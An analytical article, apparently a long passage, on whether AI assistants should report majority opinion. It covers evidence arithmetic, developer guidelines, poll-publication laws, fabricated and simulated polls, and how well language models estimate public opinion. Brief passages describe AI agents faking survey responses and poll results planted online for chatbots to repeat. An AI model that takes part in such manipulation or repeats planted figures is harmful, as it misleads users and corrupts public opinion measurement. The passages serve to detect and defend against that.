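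That multiplier depends heavily on how much weight the simulated users give to others. Tsirtsis and colleagues give a formula for it in a simplified version of the model. If each user gives 70% of the weight to other people, and each edit keeps 90% of the original opinion, the multiplier is about 1.9. If users gave others only 13.5% of the weight, to match the response in the poll experiment, it would be about 0.15, so the long-run shift would be smaller than the effect of one round of editing. People may well give a friend's post more weight than a poll figure. But the 8.9 comes from the simulation's settings, and no human participants read the edited posts.

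The simulation also didn't include majority reports. It is most relevant to an assistant that summarises residents' posts, because any bias from earlier AI editing would carry over into the assistant's count of who supports what.

### One source of error or many

Suppose residents get their figures from 1,000 local newsletters, each with an independent error of about 5 points. A typical reader is as misinformed as someone who uses an assistant with a 5-point error. But some newsletters are too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancel. The average error across the city is about 0.16 points, and average support for the charge barely changes. If everyone instead uses the assistant and its figure is 5 points too high, the errors don't cancel, and support rises by 0.7 points.

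Using several assistants may not help much. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases across model families, possibly because developers train them on much of the same internet data. If half the variance in assistants' errors is shared, averaging answers from any number of them still leaves an error of about 3.5 points. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbots, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn that a single authoritative voice narrows users' beliefs, and propose showing several personas side by side. This could expose users to more arguments, but personas that run on one model could all repeat the same wrong figure.

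A small design choice can also affect every user at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the AI system Grok, with 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this bias to one of the four guidelines X gave Grok, which was to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. If someone notices a central error like this, it is easier to correct than many separate errors.

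The best argument for a common source is that people's own errors about public opinion often don't cancel out, as with the underestimates that Geiger and colleagues found in all 11 countries. Asking more neighbours wouldn't fix an error they share, but an accurate figure that reached everyone could reduce it. Even an imperfect figure could help. For example, if residents believe 50% support the charge when 55% do, an assistant that reports 57% brings them closer to the truth.

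The same report could make the average guess less accurate in a city where residents' guesses are scattered evenly around the correct figure of 55%. Many individuals would still become more accurate, but the average would rise from 55% to 57%.

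## Deciding whether the majority view belongs in the answer

An assistant should report the majority view when the user asks for it, when it is good evidence on the user's question, or when the user is relying on a mistaken idea of what others think. Otherwise it can usually leave the majority view out. The choice matters most on political and moral questions, where the majority view is weak evidence but can still sway an undecided user.

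No experiment has tested this rule with an AI assistant. The support for it comes from arithmetic, research into how people respond to vote counts and small surveys, and some arguments that a reasonable designer could reject.

### Starting from the user's question

| What the user wants to know | Role of a majority |
|---|---|
| What people think | The answer |
| What is true | Evidence, if those people are in a position to know |
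| What is right | Weak evidence at best |
| What will happen | Evidence, if those people can affect the outcome |
| What to do | Usually neither, unless the result depends on what others do |

The majority view is the whole answer only when the user asks what people think. An assistant that responds to that question with arguments for and against, or with "opinions vary", hasn't answered it.

On a question of fact, other people's views substitute for evidence the assistant doesn't have. If 300 hikers report that a path floods in April, most of them have probably walked it, and their agreement is a good reason to choose another route. If a river gauge gives the current water level, the assistant can report that instead, and the hikers' reports add little.

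The majority view is more useful in a forecast when the majority has more power over the outcome. A poll of likely voters is the best single guide to a binding referendum but a much worse guide to a council vote. In Gothenburg, for example, the council kept a charge that voters had rejected.

Requests for advice vary more in how relevant the majority view is. Popularity has almost no bearing on whether a user should take a job abroad, but someone choosing a messaging app needs to know which one their friends use. A majority can even be a reason to do the opposite. For example, a driver who hears that most people plan to take the bridge should consider the tunnel.

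Many questions combine several kinds of question. For example, "Is the congestion charge a good idea?" includes a factual question about traffic and a moral one about who should pay. The assistant can separate them and then decide whether reporting the majority view would help answer either.

Children make a similar distinction. By the age of eight, they prefer a group discussion for solving a Sudoku but prefer to ask people separately to find out a group's favourite fruit, according to the research that Oktar and Lombrozo review.

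### What a 55–45 split is worth

Suppose 100 people judge whether a statement is true. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and nobody's judgement depends on anyone else's. They split 55 to 45.

Suppose 100 people vote independently on whether a statement is true, each with a 60% chance of being right, and they split 55 to 45. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Opposing votes cancel, which leaves the majority with a margin of ten. Someone who had no view beforehand should now put the odds that the majority is right at 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, which is about 98% confidence.

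Now suppose the 100 people share sources so heavily that their answers are worth only ten independent judgements. The margin shrinks from ten to one, and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. That is no better than asking one of them. (Ten people can't split 5.5 to 4.5, so this treats each answer as a tenth of an independent one.)

The result is also very sensitive to how reliable the judges are.

| Chance that each judge is right | Odds for the majority side, 100 independent judgements | Odds if they are worth only ten |
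|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 50% | Even | Even |
| 40% | 58 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 against |

A little copying among judges is enough to lose most of the evidence. By the usual formula for correlated survey answers, if the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of about 0.09, 100 judgements provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and a million provide only as much as eleven.

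A large poll measures opinion more precisely, but its size alone is not strong evidence that the majority is right. Suppose 1,000 people split 550 to 450. If we assume that each person is independent and right 60% of the time, the formula gives odds of about 400 quadrillion to 1 in favor of the majority, which nobody should believe. Under those assumptions, about 600 people should have agreed, and 550 is more than three standard deviations below that. It is more likely that they share sources, that they are less reliable than 60%, or that the question has no single right answer.

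What the user already knows also matters. A user may have good reason to put the odds at 9 to 1 against the majority's view. If the majority's agreement is evidence of 58 to 1 for that view, it should move the user to about 6 to 1 in favour. If it is evidence of only 1.5 to 1, the user should still be at 6 to 1 against.

### How people weigh number, reliability and dependence

People respond to all three in simple tasks. In the studies that Oktar and Lombrozo review, which covered conspiracy theories, consumer ratings and polls, larger groups changed people's beliefs more. In an experiment on reliability, adults were more confident that the majority was right when they learned that the group had reached a consensus through real discussion than when they learned that an angry member had forced the others to agree.

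People are worse at allowing for dependence between sources. They sometimes give more weight to independent sources than to repetitions of the same second-hand information, but they typically discount the repetitions too little. In some studies, they didn't distinguish between the two unless the researchers prompted them.

A majority figure given on its own is risky when the judgements behind it are not independent. If an assistant says that most of 400 comments oppose a congestion charge, and 250 of them are copies of a campaign letter, the user will probably give the comments far too much weight. The assistant can see the duplicates, so it should discount them or at least mention them.

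Dependence between opinions doesn't always make a majority less informative. Oktar and Lombrozo point out that combining an expert's opinion with a novice's can give a more accurate result if the novice has heard the expert's view first than if each had judged alone. Residents who have all read the same competent traffic study are less independent than residents who have read nothing, but their opinions may be a better guide to what the charge would do.

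People also commonly give majority opinion too little weight. Most people in the study of 96 controversies kept their belief after learning how many others disagreed. Because a user can give a reliable majority too little weight and an unreliable one too much, an assistant can't correct both errors by making every majority sound a bit stronger or a bit weaker.

### Why popularity is not probability

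An assistant should give the idea that the Earth is flat a probability of practically zero, whether 1% or 30% of people believe it. The share of people who hold a belief is one piece of evidence about it, but in this case photographs, time zones and several centuries of navigation are much stronger evidence.

Language models can confuse how often people write something with how likely it is to be true, because they learn from what people write. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) warn against treating a model's probability for the next word as the probability of an event. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that imitates human text will say "heads" about as often as people write it, while a model meant to predict the next toss should say "heads" every time. Neither frequency is the coin's chance of landing heads, so they recommend asking the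 model to state that chance explicitly. They also cite research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, perhaps because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

An assistant should also be cautious about reporting a majority view. If it relies on how often a claim appears in its training data, it can misjudge both how many people believe the claim and how likely the claim is to be true, because these are separate quantities.

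Users can make a version of this mistake too. In *Beliefs are most swayed by social prevalence under uncertainty* (Orticio, Martí and Kidd, 2021), 366 Americans rated how likely 30 conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific claims were to be true, including the claim that the Earth is flat. They also guessed how many people out of 100 believed each claim. Later, they saw how many of ten survey respondents supposedly believed each claim and rated it again. The reported share roughly matched the participant's own guess for half of the claims and was 40 percentage points higher for the other half.

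Participants' ratings rose by 0.5 points out of 100 when the number matched what they expected and by 5.4 points when it was higher. The effect was significant for 27 of the 30 claims and largest among people who had been unsure. Each extra point in a participant's estimate of how many people believed a claim was associated with about 0.16 points more belief. That is close to the 0.14 points in the experiment with random poll figures, although the two studies measured different things.

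Orticio and colleagues describe this as people rationally combining social information with what they already think. That fits the finding about uncertainty, but a rational response also depends on what the ten strangers could have known, and they had no special knowledge of who planned the September 11 attacks. Participants also gave their second rating immediately after seeing the number, so some may have changed their rating because they thought they were supposed to.

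An assistant that volunteers the share of people who believe a false claim could make the claim a little more credible to users who had guessed a lower share. That figure is useful to someone who asks how common a belief is, but someone who asks whether the Earth is flat needs the evidence that it is not.

Scientific consensus differs from general public opinion because scientists are more reliable on scientific questions and many of them have checked the evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes an example in which a user brings up the flat Earth and the assistant replies that some people believe in it, but the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. This is a good use of the majority view, although the question is easy enough that the assistant could just as well give the evidence.

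### Whether moral agreement is evidence

Moral and political questions need separate treatment, because nobody can check how often people have answered them correctly.

The case for treating moral agreement as evidence extends the jury calculation. If some moral answers are better than others, and people do better than chance at finding them, then agreement among many people is some evidence that they are right. In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that a person who knows someone with more reliable moral judgement should sometimes defer to them, because refusing means taking a greater risk of wronging others in order to rely on oneself. Enoch is writing about individual advisers, but his reasoning would also apply to a group if we had grounds to think the group reliable.

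Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) discusses two people who disagree about abortion. They usually disagree about many related questions too, so each seems to have good reason to think the other's moral judgement is poor. Neither can settle who is more reliable without relying on the views in dispute. A user told that 60% of the public disagrees with them on abortion has the same difficulty in judging whether the majority is more reliable than they are.

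People's moral judgements are also far from independent, because people share upbringings, laws and religions. Large majorities have at times accepted slavery. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues that natural selection has heavily shaped human values, and that if moral truths exist independently of what people think, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led people to them. On that view, even worldwide moral agreement might all stem from natural selection.

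Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people who adopt a moral view because someone else holds it don't understand why it is right, and will struggle to apply it to a new case or defend it. This objection would hold even if the majority were reliable. An assistant that answers a moral question with a poll leaves users with this problem, since a percentage contains no reasons.

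If almost everyone recoils from a moral conclusion that a user has reached by a clever argument, that is probably still a reason for the user to recheck the argument. Agreement is stronger evidence when it crosses groups with different interests. If drivers and non-drivers both think that disabled residents should not pay the congestion charge, self-interest can't easily explain their agreement. A 55–45 split with drivers on one side and non-drivers on the other is almost no evidence.

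A majority opinion can matter politically even when it isn't evidence that the opinion is correct. A resident may think the charge is right but also think that a council should not impose it on a city that doesn't want it. That resident needs the poll to judge whether the council has the democratic authority to impose the charge, and the assistant should supply it if that question comes up.

### Whether to volunteer a majority

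The user often hasn't asked what others think, so the assistant has to decide whether to mention it.

Honesty is one reason to include the majority view. Suppose a user asks for help with a speech to a residents' meeting about the congestion charge, and the assistant knows that three-quarters of residents oppose it. A user who found this out only at the meeting would feel misled by an assistant that hadn't mentioned it. The majority view also shows whether a dispute is still active or almost over, which the arguments alone do not. And many people are wrong about what others think. An accurate figure can correct this, though the correction rarely changes their own opinion.

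The main argument for leaving out the majority view is that users may adopt it instead of forming their own judgement. This also harms everyone else, because the majority view becomes weaker evidence as more people learn of it. A poll of residents who form their views separately collects many judgements, but if most of them start from the previous poll's result, the new poll mainly repeats it.

Volunteering the majority view can also put pressure on someone who is already in a minority. A woman in a devout town might ask an assistant whether it is wrong to leave her religion. Most of her neighbours would say yes, but they share an upbringing and a faith, so their agreement adds little evidence to what she already knows. Telling her about it would mainly remind her that she is outnumbered. If she asks how people will react when she tells them she is leaving, the assistant should include the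 majority view, because it is important information about her safety and her family.

An assistant has more reason to be cautious about reporting majority opinion in elections, because a reported lead can shift enough votes to decide a close contest. But voters can also get polls from the news, so an assistant that never mentions them does little to protect voters from this influence.

The balance of these considerations varies from case to case, but users can ask for the majority view if they want it and can't unhear it once they've been told. This favours leaving it out of answers about values and votes unless the user asks.

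Users who are wrong about the majority view and don't know it have no reason to ask what it is, but their questions often show what they assume. "Why does nobody want this charge?" and "Is it worth signing the petition if everyone is against it?" both assume something about public opinion that a poll may contradict. If one does, an assistant should correct the assumption even if the user didn't ask about public opinion.

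### Withholding also steers

An assistant that never mentions public opinion can still favor one side. If residents underestimate support for a policy, the omission leaves their mistake uncorrected, which benefits the policy's opponents. A designer can do more damage by withholding majority views selectively, for example by having the assistant mention popular support only for policies the designer likes.

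Leaving out the majority view affects what users believe, but that doesn't mean an assistant should always volunteer it. Doing so would also influence users, generally towards whatever is already popular. A designer should therefore choose a rule that users could accept without knowing which side it would help.

One practical check is to reverse the poll result. If the assistant would tell a user that 55% of residents support the charge, but would leave the figure out if 55% opposed it, then the assistant is using the poll as an argument. Designers can run this check on thousands of questions by swapping the percentages in the source material and counting how often the assistant includes them.

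The rule should also be visible to users. An assistant that says it can provide polling on request withholds much less than one that behaves as though no polling exists. Constant offers would be tiresome, and an offer can itself suggest that the polls ought to matter, so it makes sense to offer only when a user might reasonably want the figure.

An assistant can also convey which view is in the majority without stating it. If it gives four paragraphs to the popular view of the congestion charge and one to the unpopular view, the reader will infer, perhaps wrongly, which side is bigger. Xu and colleagues found that one-sided selection in search summaries can shift attitudes without any poll figures. If a designer removes poll numbers but lets popularity decide how much space each side gets, the answer still reports the majority view, but in a way that is harder to notice and impossible to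 check.

### What developers tell their assistants

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, has no rule specifically about majority opinion. Several of its general rules are relevant, but they conflict on whether an answer should include the majority view.

It prohibits steering users towards an agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It treats withholding information as a form of lying if the assistant does so deliberately and the information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It also describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself. All three points could support mentioning the majority view.

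For factual questions, OpenAI tells the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For most moral questions, the assistant should give relevant context, including laws and social norms, without taking a stance. Social norms depend partly on what most people approve of, so this seems to allow the assistant to report the majority view as background. The exceptions are fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should clearly call wrong regardless of majority opinion.

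The hardest instruction to apply is to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A widely held but baseless belief deserves a lot of space by the first standard and very little by the second. The rule about scientific support resolves this conflict on factual questions. But questions of value may have no agreed evidence, so the attention each view gets would depend mostly on its acceptance, and the answer would become the hidden majority report described above.

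The sample answers are more cautious than this instruction. When a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, OpenAI approves of an answer that gives arguments on both sides but no polling. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder, the rejected answer begins by saying that adoption "is often considered the better choice". OpenAI says it objects to the moralistic tone, but the vague appeal to popularity helps make the answer preachy. However, an approved answer about jirgas, councils of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, says that they "remain important to many communities", with no figure or source.

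These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on objectivity in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates, though both included other small edits. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to the user who asks why nobody wants the charge.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. It counts false impressions created by selective framing as deception. On contested political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. This reticence applies only where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the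 Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some users won't like it. The rule against volunteering opinions doesn't settle whether Claude should mention a poll, because a poll reports other people's opinions. But mentioning a poll because it supports one side could still break the rule against selective framing.

Google was more restrictive in the 2024 election year, limiting which election questions its Gemini assistant would answer and sending users to Google Search for the rest. A blanket refusal is easy to apply consistently and avoids the risk of citing an outdated or invented poll. Under OpenAI's standard, however, the refusal would itself be an agenda. It also treats a request for a published poll like a request for advice on how to vote, although only the first has a factual answer.

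Documents like these describe what developers intend, but models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. A model from the same developer judged each of these results, which could have inflated the scores. Newer models have replaced both, so the existence of a gap between rules and behaviour is a better guide to current models than the exact percentages.

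### Laws on publishing polls before a vote

Some countries restrict poll results shortly before an election, and a designer may have to withhold a majority there whatever the procedure recommends.

| Country | What the law restricts |
|---|---|
| Italy | Publishing or otherwise circulating polls on voting intentions in the last 15 days, even if pollsters did the survey earlier |
| Spain | Publishing or reproducing election polls in the media in the last five days |
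| France | Publishing or commenting on election polls, by any means, on the day of the vote and the day before |
| Canada | Releasing new election polls on election day before voting closes |

Canada used to ban new polls in the last three days of a campaign, but its Supreme Court struck that law down in 1998 as an unjustified limit on free expression. The United States has no federal ban. India's ban on exit polls, described earlier, is aimed at elections held in phases.

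The differences matter for an assistant because it mostly repeats polls that others have published. Repeating an old poll on election day would be lawful in Canada but could fall under Italy's ban.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for newspapers, broadcasters and websites, and it is unclear whether they apply to assistants. A private reply to one user doesn't look much like publication. But an assistant that gives the same figure to a million people in the week before an election has about the same effect as a newspaper, and a regulator could argue that the broad French and Italian wording covers it. It is also unclear whether each law would treat a local referendum on a road charge as an election. A developer that decides to withhold polls in these periods should have the assistant say why, so that users don't conclude that no polls exist.

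### The congestion-charge questions

When the resident asks "What do most residents think?", the assistant should give the figure from a good poll of residents, if there is one. It should leave out arguments about traffic unless the resident wants them.

"Would the charge cut traffic?" is a factual question, and the best evidence is traffic counts from cities that already have a charge. Before a charge begins, most residents have never lived with one, and many have read the same few news stories, so even a large majority of them is weak evidence. Economists are a better group to cite, provided that the assistant describes the policy they were judging. A year after the charge starts, residents who drive every day know something about the roads, so their agreement would deserve more weight.

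If the resident asks whether it is fair to charge people for driving, the assistant should explain who would pay, who would benefit and what the city would do with the money. Reporting what most people in the city think adds very little to that answer. The assistant should also mention where people who would gain and people who would lose agree, such as on exempting disabled drivers.

When a user asks whether a proposal will go ahead, the answer should depend on who decides. Before a binding referendum, the assistant should give the polls and say how close they are. If the council decides, the assistant should give the parties' positions first. Public opinion then matters mainly because it influences councillors who want to be re-elected.

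When a resident asks "Should I support it?", the assistant should leave the majority view out of its first answer and concentrate on the charge's likely effects and the values at stake. The experiment with random poll figures suggests that hearing that 60% were in favour instead of 40% would make the average resident about 3 points more supportive. The difference would be about 6 points for a resident who started out exactly undecided, because undecided people responded more strongly than average. That is too much influence for a number that is such weak evidence of whether the charge is a good idea. If the resident then asks what the neighbours think, the assistant should tell them.

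The answer changes if the resident writes, "I like the idea, but everyone here hates it, so is there any point in telling the council?" If a recent poll found 55% in favour, the assistant should say so, even though the resident didn't ask for a poll, because the resident is deciding whether to contact the council based on a false belief about local opinion. If the poll found 80% against, the assistant should say that too, and add that the council may still want to hear from the other 20%.

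## Establishing what most people think

The best basis for a majority report is a recent survey of the relevant population on the user's question. When no such survey exists, an assistant can estimate opinion from what its model learned in training. On questions that pollsters ask constantly, the estimate may be only two or three percentage points off. On newer questions, it can be off by ten points or more, or show the wrong side as the majority. Summaries of comments and reviews can give too much weight to whatever people repeat most.

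Most of the research compares pollsters' or models' estimates of public opinion with other figures to test their accuracy. It doesn't examine how users respond to those estimates.

### Five checks

Suppose a resident asks an assistant with web search what most people in the city think of the congestion charge. The assistant can work through five checks in order.

1. Find a survey of the right population. A poll of voters across the state doesn't answer a question about the city, however good the poll is.
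2. Read the question that people answered, including the answer options. "Would you pay?" and "Do you support it?" are different questions.
3. Check the date and the method: when the pollster asked, how it found its respondents, who paid for the work, and whether the respondents were people.
4. Compare other surveys. If two pollsters who work differently get similar results, the figure is safer. If they disagree, the reason is often in the wording or the dates.
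5. If nothing adequate turns up, say so. The assistant can still offer the nearest survey, as long as it describes it correctly, for example as a poll of voters statewide.

The assistant should run these checks on the pollster's own document where it can, because news stories about polls often leave out the question wording, the dates or the share of people who were undecided.

### How far wording can move a majority

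In a March 2026 poll, 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 18% opposed it, but only 45% supported "amnesty" and 47% opposed it. Morris (2026) surveyed 1,035 adults for *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* and put unrelated questions between the two so that respondents wouldn't notice the pairing.

The two questions differed in policy as well as wording, though Morris attributes the 60-point swing between them entirely to wording. The amnesty question covered people who had entered the country illegally, with no further conditions. The other required a decade or more of residence, a record of paying taxes and a successful background check. Someone could consistently support the second policy and oppose the first, so we can't tell from the poll how much of the gap comes from the word "amnesty" and how much from the conditions.

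An assistant reporting majority opinion has to include the conditions people were asked about. "Most Americans support legal status for undocumented immigrants" is true based on one survey question and false based on the other. A sentence that includes the conditions about ten years, taxes and a background check describes what 76% of people supported.

Searching can make the problem worse. An assistant that searches for polls in the user's own words will tend to find polls that used those words. A user who types "amnesty" could then get the 45% figure and a user who types "path to citizenship" the 76% figure, and each would think the public was on their side. Searching for the policy under several names would help.

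### A genuine poll that was two weeks old

From July 22 to 27, the Marquette Law School Poll ran its final survey before Wisconsin's 2026 Democratic primary for governor. Marquette Law School's *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (2026) reports 38% for Francesca Hong and 7% for David Crowley in that survey. Crowley won the primary on August 11 with 39.8% to Hong's 39.3%.

Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why* (2026) attributes the miss to timing, because surveys a week before the primary showed only a hint of how fast Crowley was gaining. Hong's share barely changed between the survey and the vote, and nothing suggests that the poll was badly done.

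The survey also found that 34% of voters were undecided. An assistant that told a user "Hong leads by 31 points" on the eve of the primary would have left out the two most important facts, the survey's date and the share of undecided voters. The claim that "most Democrats support Hong" would have been false even in July.

How quickly a survey goes out of date depends on the subject. A survey can go out of date within two weeks in a primary with many undecided voters, but it probably stays current for longer on a policy that people have argued about for years. Opinion on a congestion charge can change faster once the charge begins, as it did in New York.

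### A finding about doctors from simulated people

In a March 2026 story about maternal health, Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that uses AI to simulate survey respondents. According to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, Axios presented the results as the views of American adults and later added an editor's note saying that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm.

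The method check would have caught this. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which contains Aaru's results, has "poll" in its title and refers to "respondents" throughout. Its figures for trust in physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%) look like ordinary survey results. But according to a note on the method, Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals" from demographic and behavioural data. An assistant could have learned from this note that nobody had been asked, but not from the original news story alone.

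According to the same note, Aaru's approach avoids problems of ordinary polling such as bias and tired respondents. Simulated people don't get tired, but the model that simulates them can still be biased.

Comparing the finding with other surveys would not have exposed the mistake, because the majority was probably real. *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports a February poll of nearly 1,700 adults in which the vast majority trusted public health information from their primary care physicians. The poll asked a different question, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but if anything it suggests that 52.6% was too low. An assistant that repeated the Aaru finding might have been right about what most people think but still misled the user about the evidence for it.

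### Polls that nobody conducted

In August 2026 a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of three American races, then admitted making up the results. Its Wisconsin poll had Hong 23 points ahead of Crowley. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*, its Los Angeles poll had Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, and Bass cited it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum".

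The invented poll had Hong ahead by 23 points, while the genuine Marquette survey had her ahead by 31. Hong lost, so the invented poll was closer to the result. Anyone who compared the two before the primary would have found the fake believable.

Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that checks on methods kept the Median figures out of several major poll databases. Staff at The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne noticed that basic information was missing, such as who ran Median Strategies. FiftyPlusOne also wanted to know where the firm had got its list of voters and which company had contacted some of them. Both asked the firm for more information and got no reply.

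Mary Radcliffe, who leads research at FiftyPlusOne, pointed out that this kind of screening can fail. A more careful forger could have invented plausible answers to her questions. Assistants can also check the pollster's history, which is harder to fake quickly. The Median Strategies website, for example, was little more than a week old. This check would put honest new pollsters at a disadvantage, but the assistant can still report their polls and say that the firm has no track record.

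Assistants may be easier to fool than the database staff were. The Los Angeles poll appeared in posts by accounts that collect polls, in a post by the Bass campaign and in a newspaper. A search would have turned up several pages with the same figure, all based on one invented source. Someone could also plant a false poll for assistants to find. Axios describes companies that similarly spread product rankings around the web in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

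### AI-generated answers inside real polls

A real pollster can also collect false answers if AI agents take its online survey. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, looked at seven major national polls from just before the 2024 US presidential election. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Moving the results outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*.

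These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people has one candidate ahead by 490 to 470. Just 21 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse the lead. Reversing a 55–45 majority would take 101, and reversing the 76% to 18% result on the path to citizenship would take 581. Pollsters weight their answers, so the true numbers would differ somewhat. An assistant can therefore worry much less about fake responses when a majority is large, but should be wary of naming a leader from one close online poll.

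Westwood calculated what an attack could do, but not how often AI agents take surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured this on seven platforms with five tests, including typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a machine would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed.

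Not everyone who failed was an AI agent, since people at home may paste text or look things up. Most agents are probably used to earn the fee rather than to promote a candidate. But they can still distort a result. The flagged respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the other respondents did.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build an agent. The tests never caught it, but each completed survey cost $6.23 to run and paid $1. They reasonably conclude that nobody would do this for the money. Someone who wanted to change a poll's result wouldn't need to make a profit, though, and 52 responses would cost about $324. For an important question on which opinion is closely divided, an assistant should look for at least one survey that recruited people by phone or post, or from a panel that verifies its members.

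### When the model supplies the number

If no survey passes the checks, an assistant can still get a figure from its own model. The model can estimate the split directly ("about 55% would support it"), or the developer can run a synthetic survey, in which the model plays many individual respondents and the developer counts their answers.

Direct estimates seem better. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested both methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions about political issues. The real answers came from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults, divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. To produce the synthetic answers, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group.

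Error was measured by how much of the estimated distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one, so zero is a perfect match. The average error was 0.09 for direct estimates and about 0.2 for simulated respondents, largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times when simulating respondents. Direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons, and they needed one query instead of 20.

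The model was less accurate about conservatives than about moderates. Survey results in its training data may also have raised its accuracy, since they came out seven months before its training ended in October 2023.

Gong and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error before asking the model anything. A statistical model that used only the question's wording, the group and the type of prompt explained about half of the variation in error on new questions. A developer could use similar predictions to decide when an assistant may offer an estimate and when it should say that it found no survey.

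#### "Would most people agree?"

Users often want to know what most people think, rather than the exact percentage who think it. The closest test of whether models can identify the majority view is *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). The study gave 35 models 4,407 everyday statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asked each model whether it agreed and whether most other people would. It put the same two questions to 2,046 people recruited on Mechanical Turk.

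A model's score combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. The models averaged 72%, and the best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82%. Two-thirds of the models scored below the typical person, and Mixtral-8x22B scored higher than about 65% of people. Many of the models were old by 2025, though the list included versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

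When asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, most models gave the same answer to both questions nearly all the time. A model that can't separate its own views from the public's will make something like the false consensus error, misjudging the majority wherever its own view is unpopular. Models could sometimes tell the two apart, though. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

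Some of the answers counted as model errors aren't really errors. On average, only 23 people rated each statement, and the majority on the one about showing up was 12 out of 21. If two of those 12 had answered differently, the "correct" answer would have changed.

#### Everyday manners

Models did far better in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues. In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate various behaviors are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. In 2025 the researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behavior and situation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

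The comparison favors the models because they predicted the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. A person who dislikes dogs on buses would count as inaccurate even if they knew that others don't mind. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared norm to be. This argument has some merit, but asking people to guess the average would have provided a fairer baseline.

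GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings, but it made a few strange errors. It estimated 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7, and 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. An assistant reporting these estimates would have told users that people disapprove of things they mostly accept. The four models' errors were correlated, so averaging their estimates would not have removed the problem.

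### Familiar questions and new ones

The survey company Verasight has run the most detailed tests of synthetic surveys on current political questions. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find that simulations fail. But it describes its methods in some detail and made a serious attempt to build a good simulation.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from US census data and used statistical models to assign each one a party, an ideology and a past vote. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each simulated citizen was to choose each answer to 16 questions, and compared the totals with the answers of about 15,000 real respondents.

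The simulation missed by 6.6 percentage points on average, but the average hides a large range.

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
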